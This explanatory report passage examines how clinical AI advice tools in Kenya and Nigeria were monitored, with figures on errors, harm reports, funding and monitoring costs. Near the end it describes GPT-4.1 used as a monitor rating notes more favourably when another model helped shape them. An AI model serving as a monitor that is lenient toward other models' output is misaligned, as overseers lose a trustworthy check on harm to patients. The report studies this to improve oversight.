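The panel had major safety concerns about 37 of the answers (2.5%). At that rate, a sample of 100 would contain no such answers about 8% of the time, so Penda's result is easier to explain if its team was looking only for serious dangers. A donor that asks for a safety audit should therefore say in advance what counts as unsafe.

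Clinicians fully or partly adopted the bad advice in 67 of the 115 cases, although they made no changes in response to the tool in 62% of all consultations reviewed. In 118 cases, the tool helped reduce a risk in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up reviews found that the harmful advice had not injured any patients.

Penda and OpenAI studied the second version in early 2025. Korom and colleagues compared clinicians with and without the tool across 39,849 visits, and 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 of those visits, chosen at random. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. These results imply that the raters saw a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

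Penda's staff filed 12 patient safety reports during the ten-week study. Many of the errors that the raters marked would have done no noticeable harm, but the gap between the errors marked and the reports filed suggests that a monitor who waits for staff to report problems will hear about very few of them.

One report concerned a baby who had vomiting, fever and low oxygen, and died. AI Consult had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and another check of the baby's breathing. But this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Penda's staff also watched clinicians work in every clinic and discovered that the tool became very slow when many people used it at once, which tests before the launch had not revealed. A review of the model's answers would not have found either fault, because the answers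 could still be good.

Patients' accounts were of limited help. Fewer than 40% answered the follow-up call. Among those who did, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool did not feel better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Patients were less likely to seek care elsewhere if they received inappropriate medicines (7.9%) than if all their medicines were appropriate (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients may judge a visit by whether they got the medicines they felt they needed. A ministry that relied on satisfaction surveys could miss overprescribing.

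The randomized trial at Penda later that year also found better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, the odds that a physician strongly or partly endorsed the treatment plan were 1.71 times as high with the tool. Yet treatment failures did not clearly fall. Agweyu and colleagues had designed the trial to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, so it could have missed a smaller benefit. Another possibility is that the tool improved clinicians' notes more than patients' outcomes.

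*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) tested that possibility more directly, with 21 health workers and 660 patients at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently, provided treatment and later rated both plans without being told which was which. Because of a software error, physicians always saw the unassisted plan first during the opening weeks, so the researchers analyzed ratings from only the 491 later visits.

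The health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and said the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of visits. But the physicians who had examined the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans. The rate was only 0.9 percentage points lower in the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Academic physicians also reviewed the written plans for 59 patients they had not met. They judged that the model had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients found a reduction of only 4 points, which again could be chance. The researchers chose these 59 patients partly because their first ratings were extreme, so the patients are not typical. The academics may have been right, since they had more training. But a physician who has met the patient knows things that never reach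 the notes, which is a good reason not to rely on notes alone.

The researchers used laboratory tests as a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion. After receiving the model's comments, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for urinary infections and anaemia. They did not find significantly more cases of any of the three conditions.

In the Kano study, health workers reported an error by the model in only 0.5% of visits, but 56% of them agreed in a final survey that it had made errors. Abaluck and colleagues think workers may have underreported errors during visits because they had to write an explanation for each one.

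The studies differed in who looked for harm and who paid.

| Study | Who looked for harm | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues, Kenya | Penda's quality team reviewed reports from staff; physicians whom OpenAI had selected rated the notes | OpenAI, which also took part in the analysis |
| Agweyu and colleagues, Kenya (the randomized trial) | Callers from outside Penda, a panel of Kenyan physicians, and an independent safety board that held an early review after 1,000 patients | The Gates Foundation, which had no role in the design or analysis |
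| Abaluck and colleagues, Nigeria | A physician treated every patient, so the model's advice never affected anyone's care | The Gates Foundation and a World Bank research budget |

OpenAI's involvement in the first Kenyan study is a reason for caution, but the trial it did not control also found that the tool improved the notes. Two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda, though the physicians who judged the outcomes did not know which clinicians had used the tool. All three studies were temporary research projects, and none created a permanent team to keep checking the tool afterward.

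### What monitoring costs

Monitoring budgets are hard to find. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe their audits as small, inexpensive projects but give no figures. Agweyu and colleagues report that spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents a patient, more than the model cost to run, but they do not give the cost of the callers, the physicians or the safety board. They acknowledge that the total cost of owning the tool could change this comparison.

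The staff time needed to find failures can be roughly estimated. If each follow-up call in the Kenyan trial took ten minutes, two calls to each of about 9,700 patients would take more than 3,200 hours, or nearly two years of full-time work for one person. Physicians in the earlier Penda study produced about 7,000 ratings, with two physicians rating some of the visits. At ten minutes per rating, this would have taken them nearly 1,200 hours.

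Routine monitoring can cost much less. In the imagined case of the triage tool in 200 clinics, a university telephones 1,500 patients a month. At ten minutes a call, this would take 250 hours a month, or $15,000 a year if callers cost $5 an hour, including telephone charges. Two physicians who each reviewed the same 100 notes a month would add about 400 hours a year, or $8,000 at $20 an hour. The $23,000 total is based on assumed wages and leaves out managers, home visits and data staff.

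Running the model for the triage tool's 8,000 patients a day would cost about $117,000 a year at AI Consult's price, so these checks would add roughly a fifth to that cost. For a network the size of Penda's, the same checks would cost more than running the model.

Governments do not necessarily budget on this scale. Brazil's national AI plan commits about $4.25 billion through 2028, but less than 0.5% of that, under $22 million, is for oversight and governance. That share is very low, although the percentages are not directly comparable because the plan pays for much more than running models.

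Testing a model on written cases is probably the cheapest regular check. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes*, a study in Rwanda, found that the models scored 0.7 to 0.9 points higher than local clinicians on a five-point scale, but lost 0.2 to 0.3 points when the cases were in Kinyarwanda. A test like this could warn a ministry that an update had made a tool worse in the local language. Given the results in Nairobi and Kano, however, a high score on written cases is weak evidence that patients will do better.

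AI could also make reviewing real visits cheaper. Korom and colleagues had two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, rate the same notes as the physicians. Two physicians often disagreed about whether a note contained an error, and the models' ratings matched the physicians' slightly more often than the physicians' ratings matched each other. A model could therefore check every note instead of a small sample and pass the most worrying ones to a person.

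However, the models' ratings showed a larger benefit from AI Consult than the physicians' ratings did. GPT-4.1 found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the physicians found 13% fewer. This may be because models give higher ratings to notes that another model has helped to shape. A monitor could reduce this risk by using a different company's model and having physicians check some of its ratings, but it would still need telephone calls or laboratory tests to learn what the notes leave out.

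The clinics in these studies used the tools in 2024 and 2025. Newer models will probably give better advice, but their remaining failures would take more work to find. If the rate of harmful advice fell from the 7.8% in Penda's early records to 0.78%, reviewers would have to read ten times as many notes to find the same number of cases.
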